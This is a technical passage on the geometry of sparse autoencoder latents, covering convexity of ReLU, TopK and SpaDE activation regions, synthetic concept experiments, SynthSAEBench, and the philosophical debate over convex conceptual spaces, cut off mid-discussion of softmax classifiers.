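The guarantee does not fully extend to combinations of latents. The region where several chosen latents are all active is an intersection of half-spaces, so it is convex, but its boundary can have corners. For example, two latents might be active together in the quadrant where both coordinates are positive. No flat boundary can separate this quadrant from the points outside it, because $(1,1)$ lies inside and is the midpoint of $(-1,3)$ and $(3,-1)$, which both lie outside. The region where at least one of the two latents is active is not even convex, since it contains $(3,-5)$ and $(-5,3)$ but not their midpoint $(-1,-1)$.

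The proof also requires the encoder to have a single linear step and the interpolation to take place in the encoder's input space. Tětková and colleagues note that deep networks can approximate regions of any shape, including disconnected ones. One could interpolate between activation vectors at an earlier layer, run the intermediate points forward to the SAE's layer, and check whether the latent is active there. The resulting score could fall below 1 even for a ReLU latent, because it would depend on the network's computation between the two layers.

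### How other latents dent a TopK region

Whether a TopK latent is active also depends on the scores of the other latents, so the half-space proof no longer applies. Consider an activation space with two coordinates, $x$ and $y$, and an encoder that keeps the two highest of three scores:

$$z_1 = 0.1x + 0.1y + 1, \qquad z_2 = x, \qquad z_3 = y.$$

| Point | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | $z_3$ | Active latents |
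|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(3, 0)$ | 1.3 | 3 | 0 | 1 and 2 |
| $(1.5, 1.5)$ | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 and 3 |
| $(0, 3)$ | 1.3 | 0 | 3 | 1 and 3 |

Latent 1 is active at both ends of the segment but not in the middle, so its activation region is not convex. Since $x + y = 3$ along the segment, $z_1$ stays at 1.3, and the latent is inactive where $x$ and $y$ both exceed 1.3. Two of ten equally spaced points fall in this gap, whether or not the ten include the endpoints, so the pair scores 0.8. Under the ReLU rule with the same weights, latent 1 would be active on the half-plane $x + y > -10$, and the pair would score 1.

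The boundary between latent $i$ and a competitor $j$ runs where their scores are equal:

$$(w_i - w_j)\cdot p + (b_i - b_j) = 0.$$

The boundary's normal, the direction at right angles to it, is $w_i - w_j$ rather than $w_i$. In the example, the normals are $(-0.9, 0.1)$ for the boundary with latent 2 and $(0.1, -0.9)$ for the boundary with latent 3. The cosine of the angle between them is $-0.18/0.82 \approx -0.22$, which puts them about 103 degrees apart. The two boundaries cross at $(1.25, 1.25)$, where all three scores are 1.25. Latents 2 and 3 both outrank latent 1 in a wedge beyond the crossing, with an opening angle of about 77 degrees. The region of latent 1 is the half-plane without this wedge. It is a single piece with a dent, whereas the region in the one-dimensional example of Zhang and colleagues consisted of two separate pieces.

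This makes the encoder row a poor guide to where the latent is active. At the origin, latent 1 is active with a score of 1. If we move from there in the direction of its encoder row, $(0.1, 0.1)$, its score rises, but the other two latents' scores rise faster, and latent 1 switches off at $(1.25, 1.25)$.

A TopK latent is active if its score is positive and at most $k-1$ others outrank it. Zhang and colleagues use this condition to divide the latent's activation region into pieces, one for each possible set of outranking latents. Each piece is convex because linear inequalities define it, but their union may not be convex. The example has three pieces, one where no latent outranks latent 1, one where only latent 2 does, and one where only latent 3 does.

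With $k = 1$, only the first of these pieces remains, so the region is convex again. For latent 1 it is the triangle with corners $(1.25, 1.25)$, $(0, -10)$ and $(-10, 0)$. Its boundary is not flat, so $k = 1$ guarantees convexity but not linear separability. Tětková and colleagues prove the corresponding result for a classifier that assigns each input to the class with the highest linear score, so its design also guarantees perfect convexity in its last layer. When $k$ equals the number of latents, no latent can displace another, so every region is a half-space.

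For values of $k$ in between, there is still a partial guarantee. Along a segment, the difference $z_j - z_i$ is also a mixture of its values at the endpoints. Latent $j$ can therefore outrank latent $i$ at an intermediate point only if it does so at one endpoint or both. If latent $i$ has the $r$-th highest score at one end and the $s$-th highest at the other, at most $(r-1) + (s-1)$ latents can outrank it anywhere in between. It must then stay active along the whole segment whenever

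$$r + s \le k + 1.$$

With $k = 64$, for example, if a latent ranks in the top 32 on each of two inputs, that pair is certain to score 1. Only pairs in which the latent ranks lower at one or both ends can reduce the Euclidean score. In the example above, latent 1 ranks second at both ends, so $r + s = 4$, which exceeds $k + 1 = 3$. A TopK latent that usually ranks near the top will therefore score almost perfectly, for the same kind of reason as a ReLU latent.

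### Convex cells are not the regions of latents

TopK SAEs also have convex regions that correspond to sets of latents rather than individual latents. In *SplInterp*, Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025) study the cells on which an SAE is affine, meaning that its reconstruction is a fixed matrix times the input plus a fixed vector. For a TopK SAE, a cell contains all inputs that share the same $k$ selected latents. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) likewise notes that TopK-like encoders are affine only while the selected set stays the same.

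Budd and colleagues prove that these cells form a $K$-th order power diagram, where $K$ is the $k$ of the TopK rule. An ordinary power diagram starts from a list of points $\mu_i$, called centroids, each with a weight $\alpha_i$. The cell of centroid $i$ contains every point $p$ at which

$$\|p - \mu_i\|^2 - \alpha_i$$

is smaller than the same quantity for any other centroid. If all weights are equal, each point belongs to its nearest centroid, and the result is a Voronoi diagram. Raising one weight enlarges that centroid's cell at the expense of its neighbours. A $K$-th order power diagram has one cell for each set of $K$ centroids. The cell contains the points at which every centroid in the set has a smaller value than every centroid outside it.

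To see the connection with TopK, take each encoder row as a centroid, $\mu_i = w_i$, with weight $\alpha_i = 2b_i + \|w_i\|^2$. Expanding the square gives

$$\|p - w_i\|^2 - \alpha_i = \|p\|^2 - 2z_i(p).$$

Since $\|p\|^2$ is the same for every latent, the $K$ smallest values belong to the latents with the $K$ highest scores. Budd and colleagues also prove the converse, that every $K$-th order power diagram corresponds to some TopK encoder.

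The three-latent example has one cell for each pair of latents. Each cell is convex because the mixture argument also applies to differences between scores. The region of latent 1 consists of the cells $\{1,2\}$ and $\{1,3\}$, minus any points where $z_1$ is not positive. The dent between them is the wedge-shaped cell $\{2,3\}$. With $d$ latents, the region of a single latent is a union of up to $\binom{d-1}{K-1}$ such cells.

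ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs also divide activation space into convex cells, one for each pattern of active and inactive latents, but in these two designs the cells where a given latent is active always together form a half-space. All three designs therefore have convex cells, and finding them does not show that any latent's activation region is convex.

### Encoders as projections

Hindupur and colleagues trace the different region shapes to a common description of the activation rules. A projection replaces a vector with the nearest vector in some permitted set. In their account, the encoder first computes the list of scores $v$ and then applies

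$$\Pi_S(v) = \underset{\pi \in S}{\arg\min}\ \|\pi - v\|^2,$$

where the set $S$ depends on the design. For ReLU, $S$ contains all lists without negative entries. The scores $(2, -1, 0.5)$ then become $(2, 0, 0.5)$, since zero is the closest permitted value to $-1$. For TopK, the list may also have no more than $k$ non-zero entries. With $k = 1$ the same scores become $(2, 0, 0)$, because setting an entry to zero adds its square to the distance and it is cheapest to keep the largest one. JumpReLU is a sum of two parts, a shifted ReLU and a step function. The step function is itself a projection, after a shift of one half, onto lists of zeros and ones.

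The ReLU set restricts each entry separately, so whether a latent is active depends only on its own score. The same is true of both parts of JumpReLU. The TopK set limits how many entries can be non-zero, so the entries depend on one another.

This account divides SAE training into two nested problems. The outer problem is to find weights that reconstruct the activation vectors from sparse codes. The inner problem is the projection, which determines each input's code once the weights are fixed. Classical sparse coding has no encoder and searches for the best code for each input separately, so it can choose codes that no SAE encoder of a given design would produce.

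Hindupur and colleagues argue that every encoder design carries assumptions about the data. For a latent to be active for one concept and nothing else, the region where it activates must match the part of activation space that the concept occupies. The encoder's design limits the shapes this region can have, so a single latent can isolate a concept only if the concept has one of those shapes.

| Encoder | Region of a latent | Assumption about concepts |
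|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | Half-space | A flat boundary separates each concept from the others |
| TopK | Union of hyperpyramids | Concepts differ in angle, and all have the same number of dimensions |

A hyperpyramid here is an unbounded region with flat sides and a single corner. The entry for TopK assumes an encoder with no bias other than the centring vector. All boundaries between latents then pass through one point, and whether a latent is active depends only on the direction from that point. The example with three latents doesn't meet this assumption, because latent 1 has a bias of 1 and is active along the diagonal only up to $(1.25, 1.25)$. Removing the bias would not necessarily make its region convex. With $z_1 = 0.4x + 0.4y$, latent 1 is still active at $(3,0)$ and $(0,3)$ but inactive at their midpoint, $(1.5,1.5)$.

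The assumption of equal dimensions comes from the TopK encoder's fixed number of active latents, $k$. As long as the selected set stays the same, the reconstruction can vary in at most $k$ directions. A concept whose examples vary in 30 directions needs about 30 latents for an accurate reconstruction, while one that varies in six needs only about six. ReLU and JumpReLU encoders can activate a different number of latents for each. Tests of convexity and flatness would not detect a violation of the equal-dimension assumption, because it does not concern the shape of any one latent's region.

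The argument gives a necessary condition for a perfect match between one latent and one concept. It does not imply that training will find a latent for every concept of the right shape, or that an SAE will reconstruct its inputs badly if its assumption fails. A ReLU latent can be active on every example of a concept that sits in the middle of several others, but it will also be active on some examples of those other concepts. The concept then has no latent of its own, even though the SAE responds to it. For half-spaces, the argument therefore does not support the stronger claim in *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025), a blog post about the paper, that a latent will never activate for a concept outside the permitted geometry.

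### SpaDE replaces directions with prototypes

To relax both kinds of assumption, Hindupur and colleagues designed the Sparsemax Distance Encoder, or SpaDE. Each latent has a prototype $w_i$, a point in activation space, and the encoder scores an input by how close it is to each prototype:

$$y_i = -\lambda\,\|p - w_i\|^2, \qquad a = \text{Sparsemax}(y).$$

Sparsemax projects the scores onto the set of lists that have no negative entries and sum to 1. It subtracts the same number $\tau$ from every score and sets negative results to zero, choosing $\tau$ so that the rest add up to 1. At least one latent is always active, but how many are active can differ between inputs, so concepts can have different numbers of dimensions. The learned scale $\lambda$ controls how sparse the code is.

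Suppose a one-dimensional SpaDE has prototypes at 0, 1 and 3, and $\lambda = 1$. For an input at 0.2, the scores are $-0.04$, $-0.64$ and $-7.84$. Subtracting $\tau = -0.84$ and setting negative values to zero gives the code $(0.8, 0.2, 0)$. The latent with its prototype at 1 is active only between 0 and 2.25, whereas a ReLU latent's active region would extend to infinity on one side. With $\lambda = 4$, the SpaDE latent's region shrinks to between 0.375 and about 2.06. As $\lambda$ grows further, the region approaches the prototype's Voronoi cell, which runs from 0.5 to 2.

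Hindupur and colleagues describe the region of a SpaDE latent as a union of convex polytopes, which are convex sets with flat sides. Such a union could have dents, as it does for TopK, but the region of a SpaDE latent is always convex. To see why, note that latent $i$ is active only if $\tau$ is smaller than $y_i$. Subtracting $y_i$ itself must then leave a total of less than 1:

$$\sum_{j} \max(0,\; y_j - y_i) < 1.$$

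The term $\|p\|^2$ cancels in each difference $y_j - y_i$, leaving a linear function of $p$ plus a constant. Its value at any point on a segment is therefore a weighted average of its values at the endpoints. After we take the maximum with zero, the value at that point is at most the same weighted average of the endpoint values. So if the sum is below 1 at both endpoints, it is below 1 everywhere between them.

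A SpaDE latent can enclose a cluster surrounded by others, which no half-space can do, and Hindupur and colleagues include such cases in their experiments. But one latent cannot cover a ring without also covering its centre, or two distant clusters without the space between them. The Euclidean score of a SpaDE latent is always 1, even if its prototype is random.

### Which measurements can still vary

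The table lists what each design fixes about the full region, before any training.

| Encoder and region | Euclidean convexity score | Boundary |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU or JumpReLU, one latent | Always 1 | Always flat |
| ReLU or JumpReLU, several latents together | Always 1 | Can have corners |
| TopK with $k = 1$, one latent | Always 1 | Can have corners |
| TopK with larger $k$, one latent | Can fall if $r + s > k + 1$ | Can have corners and dents |
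| SpaDE, one latent | Always 1 | Can have corners |

For a single ReLU or JumpReLU latent, a measurement can be informative only if it depends on more than the encoder. The graph convexity score does, because it also depends on where real inputs lie. However, even random latents tend to score higher when they are active on a larger share of inputs. A high score is therefore informative only in comparison with random latents that are active equally often.

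The margin between active and inactive inputs can also vary. Every half-space passes the separability test, whether its boundary runs through a strip without data or cuts through a dense cluster. A wide margin would suggest that the boundary follows a division in the data. A narrow margin is harder to interpret, because the margin depends only on the closest points.

The encoder's design does not affect tests on human-labelled concepts, because the labels determine the sets. It also does not affect a Euclidean score when the network's later layers determine set membership.

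For TopK latents, the Euclidean score can be informative, mainly about inputs on which the latent ranks low among the active ones. A researcher could report pairs of these inputs separately, so that pairs guaranteed to score high do not raise the average. The separability test is also useful, because if a flat boundary separates a TopK latent's active inputs from its inactive ones without error, the latent behaves like a half-space on that dataset, even if its full region is not convex.

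A low score on a geometric test does not make a TopK latent a worse match for a concept. Higher-ranked latents can remove a latent's positive scores, which Zhang and colleagues call rank interference, and they show that this can reduce errors as well as add them. Suppose a concept has 100 examples, and a latent's score is positive on 80 of them and on 40 other inputs. Under the ReLU rule, the latent makes 60 errors, of which 20 are misses and 40 are false alarms. If higher-ranked latents remove its positive scores on 5 of the concept's examples and 30 of the other inputs, the total falls to $60 + 5 - 30 = 35$. F1 rises from about 0.73 to 0.81, even though the removal may have made a convex region non-convex.

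## Experiments on synthetic data with known concepts

A latent from a real network may fit a concept badly because no latent of that design can match the concept's shape, because training missed a latent that would have matched it, or because the human label does not correspond to anything in the network. Synthetic data rules out the last reason, because researchers choose the concepts and place them in the space. They can also calculate the best score that a latent of a given shape could reach and compare it with the trained latent's score.

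Suppose all concepts have equally many examples, and a latent is active on every example of $m$ of them and on nothing else. For any one of these concepts, its recall is 1 and its precision is $1/m$, so

$$F1 = \frac{2}{m+1}.$$

This gives 1, 0.67, 0.5 and 0.4 for one to four concepts, which helps to interpret the scores below.

### Clusters that no flat boundary can isolate

Hindupur and colleagues tested their argument about encoder assumptions on six round Gaussian clusters in a plane, each representing one concept. The cluster centres are 60 degrees apart around the origin, alternately at distances 1 and 3. With a standard deviation of about 0.15, the clusters hardly overlap. The three outer centres form a triangle that contains the three inner ones, so a straight line can separate any outer cluster from the other five, but cannot do this for an inner cluster.

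They trained ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and SpaDE encoders with 128 latents each, at a range of sparsity levels, and looked at the F1 scores of the five best latents for one outer and one inner cluster. ReLU and JumpReLU reached an F1 of 1 on the outer cluster but never exceeded 0.5 on the inner one. SpaDE, whose latents respond to how close an input is to a prototype, reached 1 on both. TopK did somewhat poorly on both, although its best latent captured the outer cluster quite well.

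The theory predicts that ReLU and JumpReLU will fail on the inner cluster, but it does not explain why they scored only 0.5. With the inner cluster at $(0.5, 0.87)$, the half-plane $y > 0.43$ contains it and the outer cluster at $(-1.5, 2.6)$, while the other four centres have $y \le 0$. A latent with this region would score about 0.67. A half-plane containing three whole clusters would score 0.5, which is consistent with the paper's finding that the ReLU and JumpReLU codes for three of the six concepts were so similar that a clustering algorithm merged them. The shape of the regions rules out a score of 1, but the gap between 0.5 and 0.67 probably comes from training, which rewards reconstruction rather than the isolation of clusters.

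Two ReLU latents together could also isolate the inner cluster. By symmetry, the half-plane $0.87x + 0.5y > 0.43$ contains only the inner cluster and the outer one at $(3, 0)$. Only the inner cluster lies in both half-planes. The experiment scored latents one at a time, so it does not show that the concept is missing from the ReLU code as a whole.

SpaDE's perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks because its design assumes that distance separates concepts, and the researchers built data for which this is true. Even on this data, SpaDE's codes split one cluster into two subgroups. TopK regions are also more flexible than half-planes, yet TopK did not do well, so a model whose design allows a suitable shape may still fail to learn it.

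### Concepts with different numbers of dimensions

Hindupur and colleagues' second experiment concerns the number of active latents. They placed five Gaussian clusters in a 128-dimensional space and let them vary in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions respectively. Each smaller subspace lies inside the next larger one, and all clusters have the same total variance. The SAEs had 512 latents. The researchers divided each cluster's reconstruction error by its variance, so an SAE that always returned the cluster's centre would score 1.

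TopK's error fell below 0.2 for a cluster only when $k$ exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions. For the 6-dimensional cluster, this happened at $k = 8$. The other three designs' errors stayed below 0.2 for nearly all clusters and settings, because these designs could activate more latents for clusters with more dimensions. At one setting, the number of active SpaDE latents almost equalled the number of dimensions in every cluster.

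Counting dimensions explains part of this result. If the same 16 latents were active on every point of the 30-dimensional cluster, they could reproduce at most 16 of its 30 directions of variation, and the error would be at least $14/30 \approx 0.47$. But TopK can select different latents for different points. Suppose every axis has two latents, one for positive and one for negative values. The encoder then keeps the 16 coordinates farthest from zero, and for a Gaussian cluster centred at zero, the 14 coordinates it drops account for only about 6% of the variance. Covering all five clusters this way takes 252 latents, fewer than half of those available. The clusters in the experiment had slightly different centres, so this calculation doesn't apply to them exactly, but the need for $k$ to exceed the number of dimensions seems to be a property of these trained SAEs and not a strict limit of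 the design.

At high $L0$ (the average number of latents active per input), ReLU and JumpReLU latents also tended to be active on several clusters. The authors count this as a failure to separate concepts, but the nested clusters share directions of variation, so even in a good code, a latent that encodes a shared direction would be active on more than one of them.

### How many latents a concept needs

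Zhang and colleagues tested combinations of latents on eight separate clusters of 10,000 points each in a plane. They ranked the latents by F1 score for a concept and measured how well the region where the top $N$ are all active matches the concept. The scores below are from SAEs with 16 latents, and each is the best of ten training runs.

| Concept | Encoder | L0 | F1 with one latent | F1 with several |
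|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrounded by others | ReLU | 9 | 0.405 | 0.887 (seven latents) |
| Surrounded by others | TopK | 7 | 0.441 | 0.958 (three latents) |
| On the edge | ReLU | 9 | 0.475 | 0.996 (three latents) |

The first two rows agree with the theorem that several half-spaces can together isolate a concept that none can isolate alone. A latent that looks polysemantic by itself can therefore provide one of the boundaries needed to isolate a concept.

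The last row shows that the number of latents does not measure how complex a concept is. A single half-plane can separate the concept on the edge, and in some of the SAEs one latent matched it with an F1 of 1. At an L0 of 9, no latent had that boundary, and the best match combined three latents. With nine of 16 latents active on an average input, the average latent is active on 56% of the data, or about four and a half clusters. Latents this broad are bound to score badly alone, whatever the concept's shape. The single-latent scores of 0.405 and 0.475 are close to the 0.4 and 0.5 that half-planes covering four and three whole clusters would get.

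The number of latents needed for the surrounded concept, seven, also depends on the ranking. Three half-planes are enough to enclose a small cluster in a plane. But the method adds latents in order of their individual scores, without checking whether they exclude different neighbours, so several of the seven may exclude the same ones. A search over combinations might have found a smaller or better set.

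In a second dataset, with 12 partly overlapping clusters, Zhang and colleagues also penalised regions that extended into the empty space between clusters. For a concept that overlaps one other, combining four ReLU latents raised F1 from 0.710 to 0.928. For a concept that overlaps three others, combining five latents raised F1 from 0.283, but only to 0.626.

### A hierarchy that the labels do not contain

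The same overlapping clusters produced a hierarchy of concepts even though no label is a subcategory of another. To find it, Zhang and colleagues used a concept lattice, a structure that orders sets by containment. For each concept, they collected every latent that was active on all of its training examples, then took the region where all of these latents are active. If this region contained all of another concept, they called the first concept a parent of the second.

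The clusters lie in an inner and an outer circle, and the hierarchy mostly ran from inner to outer concepts. The regions of inner concepts covered 92–95% of their outer neighbours' points on average, while the regions of outer concepts covered only 70–73% of their inner neighbours'. The researchers pooled all ten training runs for this analysis, so the pattern does not come from selecting a favourable run.

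A small example with ReLU latents shows how this can happen. An inner cluster lies around $(1, 0)$ and an outer one around $(3, 0)$. Latent A is active where $x > 0.5$, and latent B where $x > 2$. Only A is active on the whole inner cluster, so the region of the inner concept is $x > 0.5$, which also contains the outer cluster. Both latents are active on the outer cluster, so its region is $x > 2$, which excludes the inner one. The inner concept becomes the parent of the outer concept because it is closer to the origin.

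A ReLU latent that is inactive at the origin and active at some point is also active at every point farther out in the same direction. Its score is linear, so if it rises from zero or below at the origin to a positive value at that point, it keeps rising beyond it. By contrast, a latent that is active at both the origin and an outer point is active everywhere between them. The outward hierarchy would therefore appear if training mostly produced latents that are inactive near the centre of the data, which seems likely when training penalises dense codes. This argument does not directly apply to TopK, where the researchers found the same pattern.

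Sparsity also changes the hierarchy. At an L0 of about 2, 59% of concepts in ReLU SAEs and 76% in TopK SAEs had exactly the same region as another concept. At an L0 of about 64, 75% of concepts in ReLU SAEs and 73% in TopK SAEs had a region that did not fully contain any other concept.

This matters for anyone who names latents by the concept they match best. Zhang and colleagues chose the best combination of latents for each concept, then checked which concept that combination matched best. For parents, the best match was a different concept in 83% of cases with ReLU and 80% with TopK. For children, meaning concepts that lie inside a parent's region and whose own region contains no other concept, this happened in 2.5% and 4.8% of cases. If one latent's region contains another's in a language model, that does not by itself show that they represent a category and a subcategory, because the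 same arrangement can arise from distances to the origin.

### A benchmark where flat boundaries are enough

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a much larger test in which the linear representation hypothesis holds by construction. Its data contains 16,384 known concepts in 768 dimensions, and each activation vector is a weighted sum of concept directions plus a constant vector. On average, 34 concepts are present at once. The most common appears in about 40% of the vectors and the rarest in about 0.05%. Some concepts tend to occur together. In addition, 10,880 of the 16,384 concepts are arranged in trees, where a child can occur only if its parent does and two children of the same parent never occur together.

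This benchmark can separate the effect of region shape from the effect of training. Logistic regression trained with the labels reached a mean F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common concepts. It classifies each concept with one flat boundary, so almost every one of these concepts has a half-space that matches it well. ReLU and JumpReLU latents also activate on half-spaces, so the shape of their regions would allow them to do equally well. But the best mean F1 of any SAE, at any L0 from 15 to 45, was only about 0.88. It came from a Matryoshka SAE, which trains nested groups of latents to each reconstruct the input on their own.

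The two averages are not strictly comparable. The SAE score compares each latent with the concept whose direction is closest to its decoder column, while the regression score averages over a fixed list of concepts, with a threshold tuned for each. The SAEs also had only 4,096 latents for 16,384 concepts, which encourages mixing several concepts in one latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard this mixing as part of the problem SAEs need to solve, since SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than there are concepts. Either way, a lack of suitable flat boundaries does not explain the gap.

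Raising L0 improved recall and reduced precision. Tests of convexity and flatness would not detect this change in a JumpReLU SAE, because its latents pass them at every L0. How well a latent matches a concept depends on the direction and position of its boundary, which these tests do not assess.

The benchmark also included Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time, each to explain what the previous ones left unexplained. Whether a latent is active therefore depends on the earlier choices, and its region need not be a half-space. These SAEs had the best reconstructions but matched the concepts poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions, so that concepts interfered more, the Matching Pursuit reconstructions improved while their F1 fell. They conclude that the more flexible encoder exploits the interference without learning the concepts. Flexible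 regions seem to have done harm here, although they helped in the plane, where no half-plane could isolate the inner clusters. Good reconstruction also doesn't guarantee that an SAE has learned the true features. In a separate synthetic test, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found that three of four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of them while explaining about 71% of the variance.

Known concepts also make it possible to test the evaluation metrics themselves. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the same data to check metrics against an oracle that returns the true strengths of 4,096 concepts, and against three deliberately damaged versions of a JumpReLU SAE. Two have random weights, and the third has shuffled decoder rows. A useful metric should rank the oracle first and the damaged versions last. The Euclidean convexity score would fail this check, because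 it is 1 for any JumpReLU latent, trained or damaged. Shuffling the decoder does not change the activation regions, so no test based only on those regions could detect it.

### What clusters in few dimensions leave open

The experiments in the plane show that a single ReLU latent cannot separate a surrounded concept from its neighbours, but not how often language models have surrounded concepts. Six cluster centres in five or more dimensions will usually form a simplex, the equivalent of a triangle or tetrahedron, and a hyperplane can cut off any corner of a simplex. If the clusters are small enough, a flat boundary can therefore separate each from all the others. Activation vectors in language models have thousands of dimensions, so it takes many more neighbours to surround a concept. But the models may represent far more concepts than they have dimensions, so surrounded concepts could still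 be common.

Extra dimensions, however, make it harder to enclose a concept tightly on all sides. Zhang and colleagues prove that for a smooth, rounded convex concept in $r$ dimensions, the best combination of $m$ ReLU latents has an error of at most a constant times $m^{-2/(r-1)}$, once $m$ is large enough. Halving this bound takes about 1.4 times as many latents in two dimensions, 2.8 times as many in four, 11 times as many in eight and 181 times as many in 16. They checked this with clusters in 4, 8 and 16 dimensions, using both trained SAEs and boundaries they constructed by hand. In both cases, the error fell more slowly and stayed higher as the number of dimensions grew. Two-dimensional experiments may therefore exaggerate both how hard it is to separate a concept from other data and how easy it is to keep a region from extending into empty space.

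Most of the clusters are also mutually exclusive, as Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge. A point in the plane belongs to one cluster, whereas a sentence can be in French, about cooking and sarcastic at the same time. If activation vectors are sums of many concepts, the examples of one concept do not form a compact cluster, because the other concepts present shift each example in their own directions. SynthSAEBench includes such sums, but it assumes that every concept is a direction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that this may not hold for all concepts in real networks, that they leave out more complex geometry, and that nobody knows the right number of concepts or amount of correlation to use. A design that fails on their data is unlikely to work on a language model, but success on their data does not guarantee that it will.

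The clusters and sums also do not pass through later layers of a network. A researcher can check whether a latent's region matches the set of points with a certain label, but not whether later layers treat those points alike.

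## Convexity of class regions in trained networks

In a trained classifier, unlike in synthetic data, later layers assign each activation vector to a class, so researchers can measure the shape of regions that affect the network's output. The question of whether these regions are convex comes from a theory of human concepts, and some objections to that theory are also relevant to the measurements.

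### Natural concepts as convex regions

Peter Gärdenfors represents word meanings as regions of a conceptual space. *The Geometry and Dynamics of Meaning* describes this space as made up of domains such as colour, shape and force, each with its own geometry. Objects are points, and objects that seem more similar to people lie closer together. Gärdenfors proposes that natural concepts, roughly those that many languages have a word for and that children learn without much instruction, cover convex regions. For example, if two shades count as red, every shade between them should also count as red.

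In *Spaces in the Brain*, Balkenius and Gärdenfors (2016) describe convexity as a remarkably regular property of perceptual categories such as colours, tastes and vowels. They argue that it makes categories easier to learn and communication more effective. Tětková and colleagues add that joining two convex concepts with "and" gives another convex concept, so a learner can build new categories from old ones.

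Convexity also follows from a simple theory of categorisation, in which people remember one typical example of each category, its prototype, and assign each new object to the category with the nearest prototype. If distance is Euclidean, the categories are the cells of a Voronoi diagram. Each cell is an intersection of half-spaces, one for each other prototype, so it is convex.

### Objections to the thesis

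Hernández-Conde (2017) argues in *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces* that none of these reasons makes convexity mandatory. Prototypes imply only that if an object belongs to a category, so does everything on the segment between the object and the prototype. A region with this property is star-shaped, and it can have dents like those between the points of a drawn star.

The argument from Voronoi cells also depends on how people measure distance. Psychologists often use the family

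$$d(x,y) = \Big(\sum_i |x_i - y_i|^p\Big)^{1/p},$$

which gives Euclidean distance for $p = 2$ and city-block distance, the sum of the differences along each axis, for $p = 1$. Hernández-Conde cites an experiment in which $p = 1.7$ fitted people's classifications best, and shows that the cells of nearest prototypes can then have dents.

Even Euclidean distance does not guarantee convexity if categories have different weights. Someone who has seen hundreds of dogs but few foxes might be more likely to call an unfamiliar animal a dog. Hernández-Conde models this by multiplying the distance to each prototype by $1 + 1/n$, where $n$ is the number of examples seen. Suppose the dog prototype is at 0 on a line and the fox prototype is at 3. The dog weight is about 1, and the fox weight is 1.5 because the person has seen two foxes. An animal at $x$ then counts as a fox if $1.5\,|x-3| < |x|$, which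 holds for $x$ between 1.8 and 9. Everything below 1.8 or above 9 is a dog, so the dog region has two separate pieces and is not convex.

He also questions the argument from communication. Gärdenfors supports it with work by the linguist Gerhard Jäger on how categories evolve, but Jäger's model assumes Euclidean distance, so it could not have produced evidence against convexity. Some everyday concepts also look like counterexamples, such as the concept of a swan, because swans are black or white but never a colour in between.

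In his reply, *Convexity is a testable prediction in the theory of conceptual spaces* (2019), Gärdenfors accepts much of this. He agrees that prototypes alone imply only star-shaped regions and that other distances can produce non-convex cells. But he proposes convexity as an empirical hypothesis rather than a necessary truth, and he considers the long list of possible violations a sign that it has content. He also denies that colour is a defining property of swans. If explorers found a yellow bird that was like a swan in every other respect, they would call it a swan, as Europeans did with the black ones in Australia.

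Correlations between domains create another difficulty. Suppose a space combines age and height, and people judge the two separately, so that city-block distance applies. A point then lies between two others if it is anywhere in the rectangle they span. A convex region that contains a two-year-old of 85 cm and a twelve-year-old of 150 cm must also contain a two-year-old of 150 cm. The region for "child" therefore cannot be convex in this sense and still reflect that older children are taller. *Formalized Conceptual Spaces with a Geometric Representation of Correlations* (Bechberger and Kühnberger, 2018) instead uses star-shaped regions with fuzzy edges, which can represent such correlations.

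Gärdenfors's reply makes convexity an empirical question, but a fair test needs a space that researchers fix before they look at the categories. If they can drop colour whenever including it would leave a gap in a region, the thesis becomes much harder to refute. He concedes that his prediction about shapes cannot be tested directly until someone specifies the structure of the shape domain. A network's activation space avoids this problem because its coordinates are known exactly. But nobody fitted its distances to human similarity judgements, so finding convex or non-convex regions in a network would neither confirm nor refute the thesis about people.

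### Five kinds of data, before and after fine-tuning

Tětková and colleagues measured the Euclidean and graph convexity of class regions in five networks. All five had first been trained on unlabelled data, for instance by filling in hidden parts of an image or sentence. The researchers then fine-tuned the networks, or trained them further on labelled examples, except for the image network, where they used a version that others had fine-tuned.

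For a network that had never seen the labels, the class regions come from a linear classifier trained on the frozen network's last layer. Its predictions serve as the labels in every layer, and the accuracies in the table before fine-tuning are this classifier's. The graph scores come from runs with randomly assigned labels and show what a class with no structure would get.

| Data | Classes | Graph score with random labels | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Accuracy after |
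|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (ImageNet) | 1,000 | 0.13% | 46.8% | 83.6% |
| Wrist movements | 4 | 25.05% | 72.2% | 77.0% |
| Spoken digits | 10 | 9.15% | 64% | 99.9% |
| Newsgroup posts | 20 | 5.13% | 60% | 68.9% |
| Blood cells | 8 | 12.74% | 85.3% | 93.5% |

The random scores were close to the expected $1/C$, where $C$ is the number of classes, and the real classes scored far higher. For blood cells, the graph score levelled off at 78.4% before fine-tuning and 98.9% after. Fine-tuning generally raised both scores, and in most networks they rose from the early layers to the late ones. The text network was an exception before fine-tuning, when its Euclidean score climbed sharply in the second half of the network but its graph score hardly changed.

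These results show that members of a class tend to lie near one another, but random labels are an easy baseline to beat. They scatter each class over the whole dataset, so any grouping by similarity will score higher, even a crescent-shaped one far from convex. The baseline also applies only to the graph score, because the Euclidean score uses artificial points, and shuffling the labels of real inputs does not give those points labels. The Euclidean score of about 80% in the first measured layer of the pretrained movement network is therefore hard to judge. A network with random weights and the same kind of linear classifier would be a more useful comparison.

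Before fine-tuning, the regions also differ considerably from the human categories they are named after. The measured region for "goldfish" contains the images that the linear classifier labeled goldfish, whatever they depict, and the classifier mislabeled more than half of the photographs. These regions are suitable for studying how the network and the classifier divide up activation space, but they are weaker evidence that human concepts occupy convex regions there.

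### Why the last layer is always convex

The last step of a typical classifier guarantees convex regions, whatever the network has learned. This step gives each class $k$ a linear score $a_k(z) = w_k \cdot z + b_k$ and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_k(z) = \frac{e^{a_k(z)}}{\sum_j e^{a_j(z)}} .$$

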